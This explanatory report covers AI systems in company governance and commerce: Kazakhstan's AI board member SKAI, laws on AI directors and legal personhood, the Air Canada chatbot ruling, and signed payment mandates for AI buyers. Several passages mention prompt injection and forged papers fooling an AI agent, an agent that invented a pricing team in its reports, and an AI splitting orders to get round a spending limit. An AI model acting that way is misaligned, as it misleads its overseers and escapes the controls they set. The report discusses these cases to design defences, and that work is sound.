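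SKAI attended its first board meeting on 17 October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the prime minister reminded the board about supporting Kazakh producers. SKAI then reported that the fund's purchases from them had grown by 75 percent in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and predicted that purchases would end the year well above plan. The growth figure is right, since the earlier total was 411 billion tenge. But the same account lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers in 2025 and 414 contracts with 516 producers in 2024, and there can hardly have been fewer contracts than producers. Either SKAI or a press officer made a mistake, and apparently nobody noticed, since the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* repeats the numbers.

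Managers usually report on procurement and directors question those reports, but SKAI may end up doing both. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes plans for SKAI assistants in seven areas, including procurement, finance, investments and legal services. The fund wants to combine these assistants into one. If that assistant and the board member share a model, SKAI could help to write an investment proposal and then vote on it. Fama and Jensen's separation between managing and controlling a decision would then be only nominal, much as it was when Seymour Cash approved Claudius's requests.

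It is hard to find out how SKAI has voted. The attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* shows that SKAI took part in six of its seven meetings in 2025, but not how it voted. The fund's account of the October meeting doesn't mention a vote either. By law, the minutes of a meeting held in person must show how each director voted, so the fund should have a record it could publish, which would show whether SKAI has ever disagreed with the government.

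Vyacheslav Polovinko, a media analyst, told the news agency Fergana that SKAI has only one vote and that people write its prompts, which outsiders will never see. IT specialists the agency consulted called the appointment a publicity stunt, though one thought a well-prepared dataset could make the system useful.

The fund had promised that SKAI would make its governance more transparent. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticised the fund's ineffective boards and ordered a package of reforms within a month. He also pointed out that the fund writes its own procurement rules, does the buying and checks its own compliance, and that 57 percent of its non-competitive purchases are deals between its own companies. With one vote in eight, SKAI could not have fixed any of this, but the procurement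 figures it presented at its first meeting were about growth and would not have alerted the board to the president's concern.

### The natural-person rule

The fund has described SKAI's position in different ways. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, an analysis for the law firm Unicase, reports that the fund told the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) it had elected SKAI as an independent director. The annual report lists SKAI only as a member. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its sustainability reporting for 2025, counts eight members, including four independent directors, all of them human. KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors* (2025) counts "eight people" on the December board, including the software, so the exchange seems to have had no doubts about SKAI's status.

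At least 30 percent of the fund's board must be independent directors, which means three out of eight, and the four human independent directors meet that requirement without SKAI. But investors rely on independent directors to stand up to a controlling shareholder, so it matters that the exchange notice calls SKAI independent. SKAI runs on the computers of Kazakhtelecom, which the fund controls, and was trained on documents that the fund provided. A human director who worked for Kazakhtelecom would hardly count as independent.

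The more basic problem is that under Article 54 of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, a director "may only be a natural person" (Ospanov's translation). When the country's association of minority shareholders raised this, the fund cited its own special statute, under which the sole shareholder elects the board. Ospanov answers that this rule determines who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. The general company law applies to the fund wherever its statute has no rule, and the statute contains no criteria for board membership. On the fund's reading, the government might also be able to elect another company to the board, which the general law does not allow.

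Ospanov has the better argument. The fund's own sustainability reporting also supports him. It describes the criteria for electing directors as following the joint-stock company law, which requires directors to be natural persons.

### Could anyone overturn the board's decisions?

Ospanov's concern is whether a court could overturn a decision that SKAI took part in, though he does not dispute the appointment itself. The board decides on bond issues, share sales and the purchase of large stakes in other companies, so an investor could lose a lot of money if a court cancelled one of these decisions.

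Only a shareholder, or a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, can bring such a challenge. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which put SKAI on the board. That leaves a dissenting director who is willing to sue over a decision of a board that the prime minister chairs. The risk is therefore small at present, though a future government might be more willing to sue. Ospanov advises investors to get a written promise of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision on procedural grounds.

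If SKAI is not validly a member, the board could fall short of a quorum, the number of directors who must take part for a decision to count. The legal minimum is half the board. If SKAI and three humans took part, they would be four members out of eight, which is enough, but without SKAI as a valid member the count would be three out of seven, which is too few. In 2025 five human directors took part in all 21 meetings, so the board would have met the legal minimum without SKAI.

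SKAI's vote could also matter when the humans are almost evenly split. If they vote four to three to buy a power company and SKAI votes against, the result is a tie, and the purchase fails unless the fund's charter gives the chairman a casting vote. A court that ignored SKAI's vote would find that the purchase had passed.

Directors can also vote by absentee ballot, returning written votes instead of meeting. The board held five meetings in person in 2025, and SKAI took part in six, so at least one of the six was by absentee ballot. Ospanov asks who would sign such a ballot for SKAI, since directors may not transfer their functions to anyone else.

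An employee who only copies SKAI's answer onto the form is acting much like a secretary who types up a director's dictated vote. But the employee may also have written the prompt and chosen the documents. The employee could also rerun the model after an unwelcome answer and might get a different one, as GPT-4o gave different answers to the same question in Andon Labs' replays of the dismissal case. An employee who can do these things has real authority over the vote. The fund could reduce this risk by fixing the prompt and documents before each meeting, counting only SKAI's first answer, and giving the other directors copies of the prompt, documents and answer.

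### Control and independence

Kazakhstan's law on artificial intelligence, which Tokayev signed after SKAI joined the board, makes SKAI's position more awkward. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Adopts First Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence* reports that the law defines AI as a tool for assisting people. Zakonpravo.kz's *Article 8. Responsibility and accountability of the Law on Artificial Intelligence* requires the owners and users of an AI system to keep it under constant control. The law also sorts AI systems by how far people can intervene, according to zakonpravo.kz. With a low-autonomy system, a human always makes the final choice. People can correct or cancel the decisions of a medium-autonomy system, but not those of a high-autonomy one.

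A director's vote does not fit well with any of these. Company law requires directors to exercise objective, independent judgement. If someone at the fund can correct SKAI's vote before it counts, the judgement belongs to that person. If nobody can, the fund will struggle to show that it keeps SKAI under constant control.

A shareholder can remove a human director but can't change a vote the director has cast. The fund could treat SKAI the same way by letting the government dismiss it but barring everyone from changing its votes. That would at least be coherent, though a court might still classify SKAI as a high-autonomy system, and the AI law leaves the rules for those systems to other legislation.

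### The observer in Abu Dhabi

International Holding Company, an investment company in Abu Dhabi, avoided these problems in 2024 by giving an AI system a non-voting observer's seat on its board. The technology company G42 developed the system, called Aiden Insight. Ospanov writes that Aiden follows the discussion, picks out its main themes and offers data and recommendations as the directors talk. According to Fergana, a 2025 version runs on the investment company's own infrastructure and can analyse its whole portfolio.

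Because Aiden has no vote, nobody has to decide whether it counts towards a quorum or who signs its ballot. The human directors make every decision and are liable for it. The company seems to lose little by withholding the vote, since one vote in eight seldom changes a result, while a persuasive analysis can change all the other votes. Even without formal authority, Aiden could easily have more real authority than SKAI.

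The company should also record Aiden's influence. If Aiden recommends an acquisition and the directors approve it ten minutes later, the board minutes should include the recommendation and their reasons for following it. Otherwise the company may never find out how much of its strategy comes from Aiden.

### Directors and officers in Delaware

About two thirds of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Section 141(b) of the state's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, so an AI could not serve on the board of a Delaware corporation.

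The rule for officers is looser. Under Section 142, the company's bylaws or the board set officers' titles and duties, and an officer must be a "person", not specifically a "natural person". Delaware's general definition of a person covers companies as well as individuals, so a company could arguably be an officer. But software is neither, and a board that named an AI chief executive would be relying on a gap in the wording that the legislature probably never considered.

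A board can avoid this risk by appointing a human chief executive and letting the AI make many of the decisions. The human would keep the legal duties of the office, and agency law would determine whether the AI's contracts bind the company. Altman had something close to this in mind for OpenAI.

Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009) that officers owe the company the same fiduciary duties as directors. These are the duties of someone who manages other people's property, and the main two are care and loyalty. The duty of care requires officers and directors to inform themselves properly before they decide. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the court found that Trans Union's directors had breached this duty by approving the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute presentation and without reading the agreement. The duty of loyalty requires officers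 and directors to put the company's interests before their own.

Directors' duty to oversee the company is part of their duty of loyalty. Under the *Caremark* ruling of 1996 and later cases, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court let a claim go ahead against the directors of an ice cream maker whose contaminated products killed three people, because the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers, within their own areas of responsibility.

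A board that hands decisions to an AI must also oversee it. The board would need reports from other sources, because an AI's own reports can be false. Andon Labs, for example, could not rely on an agent that invented a pricing team. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. The provision on experts again uses the word "person", so it is unclear whether it would protect directors who relied directly on an AI's analysis.

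### The signature on the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act places a more personal duty on the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company listed in the United States, or the people who do those jobs under other titles. They must each certify every annual and quarterly report, confirming that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses and any fraud by management.

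An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 10 years, or up to 20 if the violation was wilful. The officer may also have to repay bonuses if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. Nobody else may sign for the officer under a power of attorney.

| Duty | What an AI could do | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Read every page of a merger agreement and compare it with hundreds of others | Money of its own to pay damages for gross negligence |
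| Loyalty | Decide without shares, a bonus or a cousin among the suppliers | Evidence that its training does not favour other interests |
| Oversight | Check every payment and complaint each day | Reliable initiative, which Luna lacked when an employee kept arriving late |
| Certifying the accounts | Test the figures and the controls behind them | Someone who can go to prison for a false signature |

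An AI could therefore do much of the work behind these duties, in some cases better than a busy executive. It could, for example, have read the agreement that the Trans Union directors approved without reading. But courts enforce the duties by making people pay or, for false accounts, by sending them to prison, and neither penalty has much effect on an AI.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, expects the duties of care and loyalty to matter less as automation advances. When software can calculate the best decision, managers have less discretion for the law to regulate, and their role becomes more like that of a trustee who protects the property. But Fagan notes that no company has yet eliminated managers' discretion, because circumstances change unpredictably. Most decisions that can be calculated in advance do not need a chief executive.

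Certification gives a listed company a practical reason to keep human executives with real power. A chief financial officer who has to vouch for the internal controls would be foolish to sign if she could not inspect or block the AI's transactions. A small private company, such as the one Skyfall wants to buy, doesn't have to certify its accounts in this way.

### Ohio's bill

On 23 September 2025, three days before SKAI joined the board in Kazakhstan, a member of the Ohio General Assembly introduced *H. B. No. 469*, which would prohibit an AI system from serving as an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or in a similar role. The bill would void any attempt to appoint one. It would also declare AI systems nonsentient, deny them legal personhood and bar them from owning property or marrying.

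Under H.B. 469, the owner or user of an AI system would be responsible for the harm it causes, and the developer could be liable if a design defect led to the harm (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not reduce anyone's liability.

If the shop were in Ohio, the bill's ban on titles would probably require Andon Labs to stop calling Luna a manager, but someone at the lab could take the title while Luna kept ordering candles. The bill's supervision rules would have more effect. Owners would have to maintain proper oversight of any AI whose output could affect people's welfare, property or safety, and inadequate supervision could count as negligence.

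The bill's scope is also uncertain. It defines AI as any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning or problem solving, but does not define a "similar role". A program that assigns shifts and approves leave does part of a manager's job, and a court would have to decide whether the company had appointed it to a role.

In April 2026, the Ohio House of Representatives still listed *House Bill 469* in its Technology and Innovation Committee. The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the legislature's two-year session ends on 31 December 2026.

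Other states have enacted narrower laws. In 2022, Idaho barred AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment from personhood. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws do not mention company offices, but they would make it harder to argue that "person" in a state's rules on officers includes software.

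### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, thinks software could run a company without holding office. His paper *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) describes a way to do this with a limited liability company (LLC), a kind of American company whose owners are called members. A person founds an LLC as its only member and writes an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that requires the company to do whatever a certain program decides. The founder then leaves, and the program controls a company that has no members but can still own property and sign contracts.

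The obvious obstacle is a model law, adopted by many states, under which an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. If a court disagreed, two such companies could perhaps become each other's only member, so that neither would ever lack one.

Matthew Scherer rejects this reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He argues that legislatures wrote these laws for companies that have owners, and that courts would not interpret them as accidentally giving software a legal identity. The 90 days make sense as time to find a new member, for example after the only owner dies. The model law's wording also supports him, since it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, and it is not obvious that such an agreement can govern a company forever after the last member has left.

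Lynn LoPucki accepts that software can control a company and finds this alarming. *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that many kinds of company in many countries would allow such control. States and countries compete for company registrations, and a company can move if one of them changes its rules, so a ban in one place would achieve little. LoPucki also points out that American authorities often do not know who controls the companies they register. If anything, this problem has got worse, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule that would have made many of them report their owners.

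Scherer is probably right about how a court would rule, but a court can only rule on a company that somebody brings before it. Fagan gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects subscriptions and pays its own bills. If the record of its owners disappeared, the newsletter would keep running, and it might be years before anyone noticed that it had no owner.

Most businesses have little reason to try Bayern's method, because a founder who leaves the company also gives up its profits. LoPucki therefore expects companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody for the police to arrest is an advantage. Fagan would let whoever first takes control of ownerless software keep it, and would pay a bounty where the software is not worth having. This may work for a newsletter but is less promising for a criminal business hiding from the police.

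A company with no members, such as Bayern's, would completely fail the test of answerability because nobody would have the right to dismiss the program. By contrast, Samruk-Kazyna's shareholder can remove SKAI from the board at any time, and Andon Labs can switch Luna off.

### Legal personhood

Legislatures could solve this more directly by making AI systems legal persons, as they did with companies. On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV warned a group of AI scientists that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

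Suppose a manufacturer registers its AI purchasing agent as a legal person and gives it $10,000. The agent orders $1 million of steel and cannot pay. The steel supplier can recover only the agent's $10,000, while the manufacturer, which chose the agent and would have profited from a good deal, owes nothing. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017) that people would use artificial persons in this way to escape liability. A manufacturer can already try this with a poorly funded subsidiary, but a subsidiary has human directors whom a court can question and punish.

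The best argument for making an AI a legal person is that it might help the people harmed by its mistakes. Companies have no feelings or conscience either, but the law treats them as persons because it is useful to have a single defendant with its own assets. When an AI causes harm, it is often unclear whom to sue. If a mistake in SKAI's analysis led to a disastrous investment, the people who built the language model, the company that runs the computers and the staff who wrote the prompts could all blame one another. If SKAI were a legal person with compulsory insurance, the injured party could claim from SKAI without first working out which of them was at fault.

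Lawrence Solum's *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992) asks whether an AI could serve as a trustee. It considers the objection that an AI could not pay damages, and suggests that the AI could be insured. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

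But a legislature could get nearly the same benefit by requiring the owner of an AI to insure it and making the owner liable regardless of fault. The victim would have one defendant and a guaranteed payment, and the owner would still have a reason to supervise the AI, because a bad record would raise the premium. Personhood would add something only where an AI has no owner, and it would be better to ensure that every AI has one.

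Some philosophers instead argue for personhood on the grounds that AI systems may one day have interests of their own that deserve protection. Even if they are right, it would not follow that an AI should hold company office, since a baby has legal rights but cannot be a chief executive.

Delaware and Kazakhstan both reserve board seats in ordinary corporations for natural persons, so legal personhood would not qualify an AI for one. Companies are already legal persons in both places, and they cannot be directors either. To give SKAI an undisputed seat, Kazakhstan would have to amend Article 54 or write an exception into the fund's own statute. It would also have to decide who pays when SKAI votes for a deal that loses money. Under current law, directors who voted against such a deal are generally exempt from liability, so if SKAI cast the deciding vote, any claim for damages would fall on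 the humans who voted with it.

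## Proving authority to outsiders: Air Canada's chatbot and signed payment mandates

An AI system can cost a company money even if it holds no office there. In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, false information about refunds, and the airline had to compensate him. The sum was small, but any company that lets an AI deal with customers or suppliers has the same problem, because outsiders can't see the company's authority matrix and have to guess what the AI may agree to.

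### The bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its reply linked to a page on which the airline ruled out reductions after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied for the reduction within a week. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

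Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline never explained why. The tribunal took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

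Air Canada had to pay Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been $670.88, but the tribunal made two $10 arithmetic errors, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.

The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation. A business commits this wrong when it owes someone a duty of care, carelessly tells them something untrue, and they reasonably rely on it and lose money. The tribunal did not ask whether the chatbot was Air Canada's agent or had authority to promise a refund, so the case is weak support for the claim that a company must honour every deal its AI makes.

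This distinction can affect how much a company owes. Damages for misrepresentation make up for what the customer lost by believing the statement, while damages for breach of contract give the customer the value of the promise. For Moffatt, the two came to about the same amount. But suppose a customer had paid $1 for the Cybertruck that Andon Labs' agent agreed to sell at that price. The customer would have lost $1 by believing the agent, whereas a binding contract would have been worth the price of the truck. (A court would probably refuse to enforce it, because anyone could see that the price was a mistake.)

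Business Law Today points out that a tribunal, not a court, decided *Moffatt*. Air Canada also argued its case poorly and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. That seems right, since the tribunal treated the chatbot as one more part of the website.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

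Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that American courts often follow, requires both the agent and the principal (the one the agent acts for) to be persons. The agent must also consent to act under the principal's control. Software is not a person and cannot legally consent, so the Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them, and the same reasoning applies to an AI purchasing agent.

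A company is in a weaker position when software makes an unauthorized purchase than when an employee does. If an employee signs a contract without authority, the company may be able to reject it, and the seller can then sue the employee for wrongly implying that they had authority. If the contract does bind the company, the company can claim its loss from the employee. With software, neither the company nor the seller has an employee to sue. The company will also struggle to argue that its own tool acted without permission, just as a shop would struggle to argue that its label printer exceeded its authority by printing the wrong price.

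### Contracts that nobody read

A contract requires two parties to agree, which poses a problem when two programs negotiate it unsupervised. American legislatures addressed this long before language models. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it or reviewed the terms. The Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", although its drafters' comments describe it as a tool. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar rule, provided that the program's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind.

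The 1999 Act lets a seller prove that attribution in any way, including by showing that a security procedure worked. It also gives individuals a limited right to cancel if they make a mistake while dealing with a company's program. A company whose own program makes the mistake has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

Those rules suit a program that reorders paper when ten packs are left, because somebody chose the number ten. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a harder case in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold one currency for about 250 times its market price, and the exchange reversed the trades. The firm won the case. To decide whether it had knowingly exploited a mistake, the court looked at what the programmer knew and had in mind up to the time of the trades. That test works for a program that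 follows fixed rules, but it would work much less well for an AI agent that negotiates, since the people who set it up may never have thought about the deal it eventually makes.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 as a template for national laws. It attributes an automated system's action to whomever the parties have agreed on or, without an agreement, to the person who uses the system to take that action. Under this rule, Air Canada's apparent argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail.

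The model law also bars the other party from relying on the system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew this or should have known. Suppose an AI agent orders 4,000 chairs for an office of 40 people. A seller who knows the size of the office could not insist on the sale, but a seller who supplies large hotels and has no reason to find the order odd could. The rule applies only in countries that have enacted it.

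### A deal the AI was forbidden to make

Actual authority is the power a company has given someone. Apparent authority is the power outsiders may reasonably assume someone has because of what the company has said or done. A company can therefore owe money on a contract it had expressly forbidden.

Suppose a company introduces its AI to suppliers as its "purchasing manager", gives it a company email address and pays for its first 20 orders without question. The AI's internal instructions forbid contracts longer than a year, but it agrees to a three-year cleaning contract at $2,000 a month, or $72,000 in all. The cleaning firm doesn't know about this limit, and the contract looks similar to its contracts with other offices of that size.

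If a human manager had made the contract, the company would very probably be bound by it. Courts have not settled whether apparent authority applies to software, but the company would gain little if it did not, because a court could treat the AI as a tool and the contract as the company's own act.

The AI's own claims about its authority should count for less. Apparent authority has to come from the company's words or conduct, so an agent cannot create it just by saying that it may sign. But giving the AI a job is also conduct by the company. If the AI is a purchasing manager, a supplier may reasonably assume that it can make purchases, though not that it can sell the company's headquarters.

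The company could have avoided the problem by telling its suppliers that the AI cannot agree to anything longer than 12 months, since a supplier that knows the limit cannot reasonably believe the AI may exceed it. This takes almost no effort, but it doesn't help a supplier that has never dealt with the company. Such a supplier also runs the risk that the message comes from an impostor and nobody will pay, so it needs evidence it can check before it ships the goods.

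### Who signs what

A signed mandate is meant to provide that evidence. It is a record of what an AI agent may buy or do, with a digital signature, which is a number computed from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may spend. Either kind can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which ties it to one exact purchase.

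If the user is present, they look at the final basket and approve the closed mandates themselves. If the user wants the agent to buy something later without them, the process produces five documents.

| Document | Who signs it | What it contains | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout mandate | The user, or the agent's provider once the user has approved | Permitted merchants and items, and the agent's public key | The merchant |
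| Open payment mandate | The user, or the agent's provider once the user has approved | Limits on amounts, payees, payment methods and dates, and the agent's public key | The credential provider (such as a digital wallet) and the payment processor |
| Checkout | The merchant | The exact items and price | The merchant, against its current basket |
| Closed checkout mandate | The agent | A digital fingerprint of the checkout | The merchant |
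| Closed payment mandate | The agent | The exact amount, payee and payment method, with the same fingerprint | The credential provider and the payment processor |

The sample mandates in AP2's documentation are for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The user allows one pair from one named shop for at most $200, and the agent buys them for $199. If the agent tried to use the same mandates to buy a $199 watch, the shop would have to refuse because the watch is not among the permitted items.

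The user approves mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary software without a language model. Ordinary software must also carry out every check. AP2 requires this because it "assumes that preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as a product description. The protocol therefore treats every language model involved as a possible attacker. This is sensible given cases like the forged board papers that ended Seymour Cash's time in charge at the Wall Street Journal, since papers without a valid signature would have failed the check however convincing they looked.

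Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant can verify that the mandate traces back to a key it trusts, that the agent using the mandate is the one named in it, and that the basket meets every condition. It must reject any condition it doesn't recognise. The agent shows the merchant only the relevant parts of the mandate, so the sneaker shop need not learn which other shops the user would have accepted. The spending limit goes to the payment companies instead.

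The merchant also can't tell whether the person who approved the mandate was entitled to spend the company's money. The protocol was written mainly for consumers, who spend their own money. An employee with a $1,000 limit could approve a mandate for $10,000, and every signature would be valid. A company that uses such mandates would have to keep the signing key in a system that checks each mandate against the company's authority matrix before signing it.

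If something goes wrong, the mandates and the matching receipts show what each party approved. AP2 leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss.

### Expiry and withdrawal

A mandate can have an expiry time, and AP2 recommends the shortest period in which the agent can complete its task. The sneaker mandates last one hour.

Withdrawing a mandate early is harder. The documentation advises the agent's provider to give users a way to manage their active mandates, but defines no procedure for telling every merchant and payment company that a mandate is no longer valid. A merchant that checks only the signature and the date would still accept a withdrawn mandate. In practice, the company would ask its card or wallet provider to block payments, which should keep the money from being paid even if the order still goes through.

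A further legal risk is that apparent authority can outlast actual authority. Suppose a company discovers that someone has copied its AI buyer's key and switches the agent off at noon, but the agent's mandates run until midnight. If an order arrives at three o'clock with a valid mandate, a supplier that hasn't heard about the shutdown could argue that it reasonably relied on the mandate. The company could reply that a thief placed the order, but it would be in a stronger position if the mandate had expired at one, before the order arrived.

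Very short mandates have a drawback too. A buyer that works 40 hours a week on one-hour mandates needs a manager to approve 40 mandates a week, and a manager who approves that many will soon stop reading them. For routine supplies, a week-long mandate with a low total limit may well be safer.

### The protocol in late 2026

In April 2026 Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, which replace passwords. The alliance's payments group is also working from Mastercard's rival framework, Verifiable Intent, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says Mastercard developed it with Google, so the two frameworks may well merge into one standard.

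Evidence that many people use AP2 mandates is hard to find. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Expands AI Mode Purchases To US, Australia, and India* that shoppers in all three countries can now buy products inside Google's AI search. That checkout runs on the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which covers the whole purchase. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* describes how to add the signed mandates as an extension, but a shop can offer the checkout without them.

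In November, Google's Gemini assistant also gained a task mode that can complete purchases. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reports that American users can pay by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens, which stand in for the card number. Newsroom America mentions spending caps and files the story under "Agent Payments Protocol" (AP2), but that label doesn't prove the caps rely on AP2 mandates.

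EMVCo, the card networks' joint body for chip-card standards, is proposing a service that would let payment companies register, look up and manage what a consumer has authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). A shared register could make withdrawing an authorisation much easier, if everyone consulted it before each payment. In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS doubts that any single protocol will win, so a company's AI buyer may need several kinds of mandate for different suppliers.

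Customers are also cautious. In a survey cited by PYMNTS, 56 percent of consumers would let an AI agent search for and compare products, but only 37 percent would let it authorise payments. Andrew Shikiar, the FIDO Alliance's chief executive, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that real deployments exist but people hesitate when the stakes are high. He lists the ability to revoke an agent's authority at any time as work still to be done. That is a serious gap for a company that wants an AI to sign large contracts.

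### Delegating more than payments

Tobin South, Samuele Marro, Thomas Hardjono and colleagues proposed a broader scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). It extends the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry three digital tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a delegation token links the two and sets out what the agent may do. A website or supplier could check all three before letting the agent book a meeting room or open a customer file.

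Companies would find this fairly easy to adopt, since many already use these standards to manage staff logins. They could also link each agent to a named employee and cut off its access when that employee leaves.

South and colleagues also consider how to write the limits. People prefer to give instructions in plain language, but a language model may misread them or someone may persuade it to ignore them. They suggest having a model translate the instructions into precise permissions that a person can review and ordinary software can enforce. The review matters because "spend up to $5,000 on laptops" might mean $5,000 per order or in total.

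### Separating the proposal from the permission

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) starts from the principle that working out what to buy should never give an agent the power to buy it. Its design applies inside the company, before any money leaves.

The agent first fills in a structured proposal with the amount, recipient, payment route and other details. Separate software with no language model checks the proposal against the company's current rules, the agent's registered purpose and any human approval the rules require. If the proposal passes, the software issues a permission that covers only that proposal. The payment system then pays only if the permission is genuine, matches the proposal exactly, has not expired and has never been used. As in COSO's guidance, each agent must also have a named human owner.

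Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 invented cases across four areas of finance. Eight were legitimate transactions, 36 were attempted unauthorised transactions, and in four the payment went through but the service never arrived. They compared their system with two others, one that let the agent pay directly and one that checked the rules in the same software that ran the agent.

All three accepted the eight legitimate transactions. The direct agent also carried out all 36 unauthorised ones, and the system with built-in checks carried out 20. The built-in checks caught excessive amounts and missing approvals, but missed outdated rules, injected instructions, reused permissions, and changes to the recipient or payment route after the check. The separated system blocked all 36. It also left the four undelivered services unresolved, while the others marked them complete.

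These figures describe the designs but are weak evidence of how often real attacks would succeed. The tests used no language model, and the researchers wrote both the defences and the attacks, so a perfect score is about what one would expect. The comparison is still useful because it shows that the second system failed after checking the order, when somebody could still change it before payment.

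### Four orders of 4,000 dollars

Suppose a company lets its AI buyer spend up to $5,000 per purchase, and anything larger needs a manager's approval. One afternoon the AI places four $4,000 orders with the same supplier, each for four laptops, for a total of $16,000.

The AI may not be trying to evade the limit. The signatures would look the same whether four teams each asked for laptops or the system rejected a single order for 16 and the AI found another way to complete it.

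| Check | What happens |
|---|---|
| Valid signatures | All four orders pass |
| Approved supplier | All four orders pass |
| Maximum of $5,000 per payment | All four orders pass |
| One purchase per mandate | The second order fails, unless the AI has a separate mandate for each |
| No more than one purchase a week | The second order fails if it uses the same mandate |
| Total budget of $10,000 per mandate | The third order fails, because it would bring the total to $12,000 |
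| Limit of $5,000 per supplier per week, across all mandates | The second order fails, because it would bring the total to $8,000 |
| Monthly review by the finance team | Someone may notice the pattern after the company has paid |

AP2 supports the budget and the weekly frequency limit, but the company has to include them in the mandate. An open mandate without them is meant for one purchase. Credential providers may reject a second use but don't have to, so enforcing the one-purchase limit depends partly on the agent's own software.

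The company also has to enter amounts in the right units. AP2's documentation defines the maximum per payment in cents, but its example budget, 1000.00, appears to be in dollars. If the company entered its $10,000 budget as 1,000,000 cents and the payment software read that as dollars, the AI could spend $1 million.

Even a correct budget covers only one mandate. If the AI holds four mandates with a budget of $5,000 each, all four orders go through. Gong and colleagues' system would issue a separate permission for each order unless the company's rules required it to add the orders together. Their 36 attacks include amounts over the limit and reused permissions, but no split purchases. Mattermost's rule of adding up related purchases would catch the split only if the total covered every agent and every mandate.

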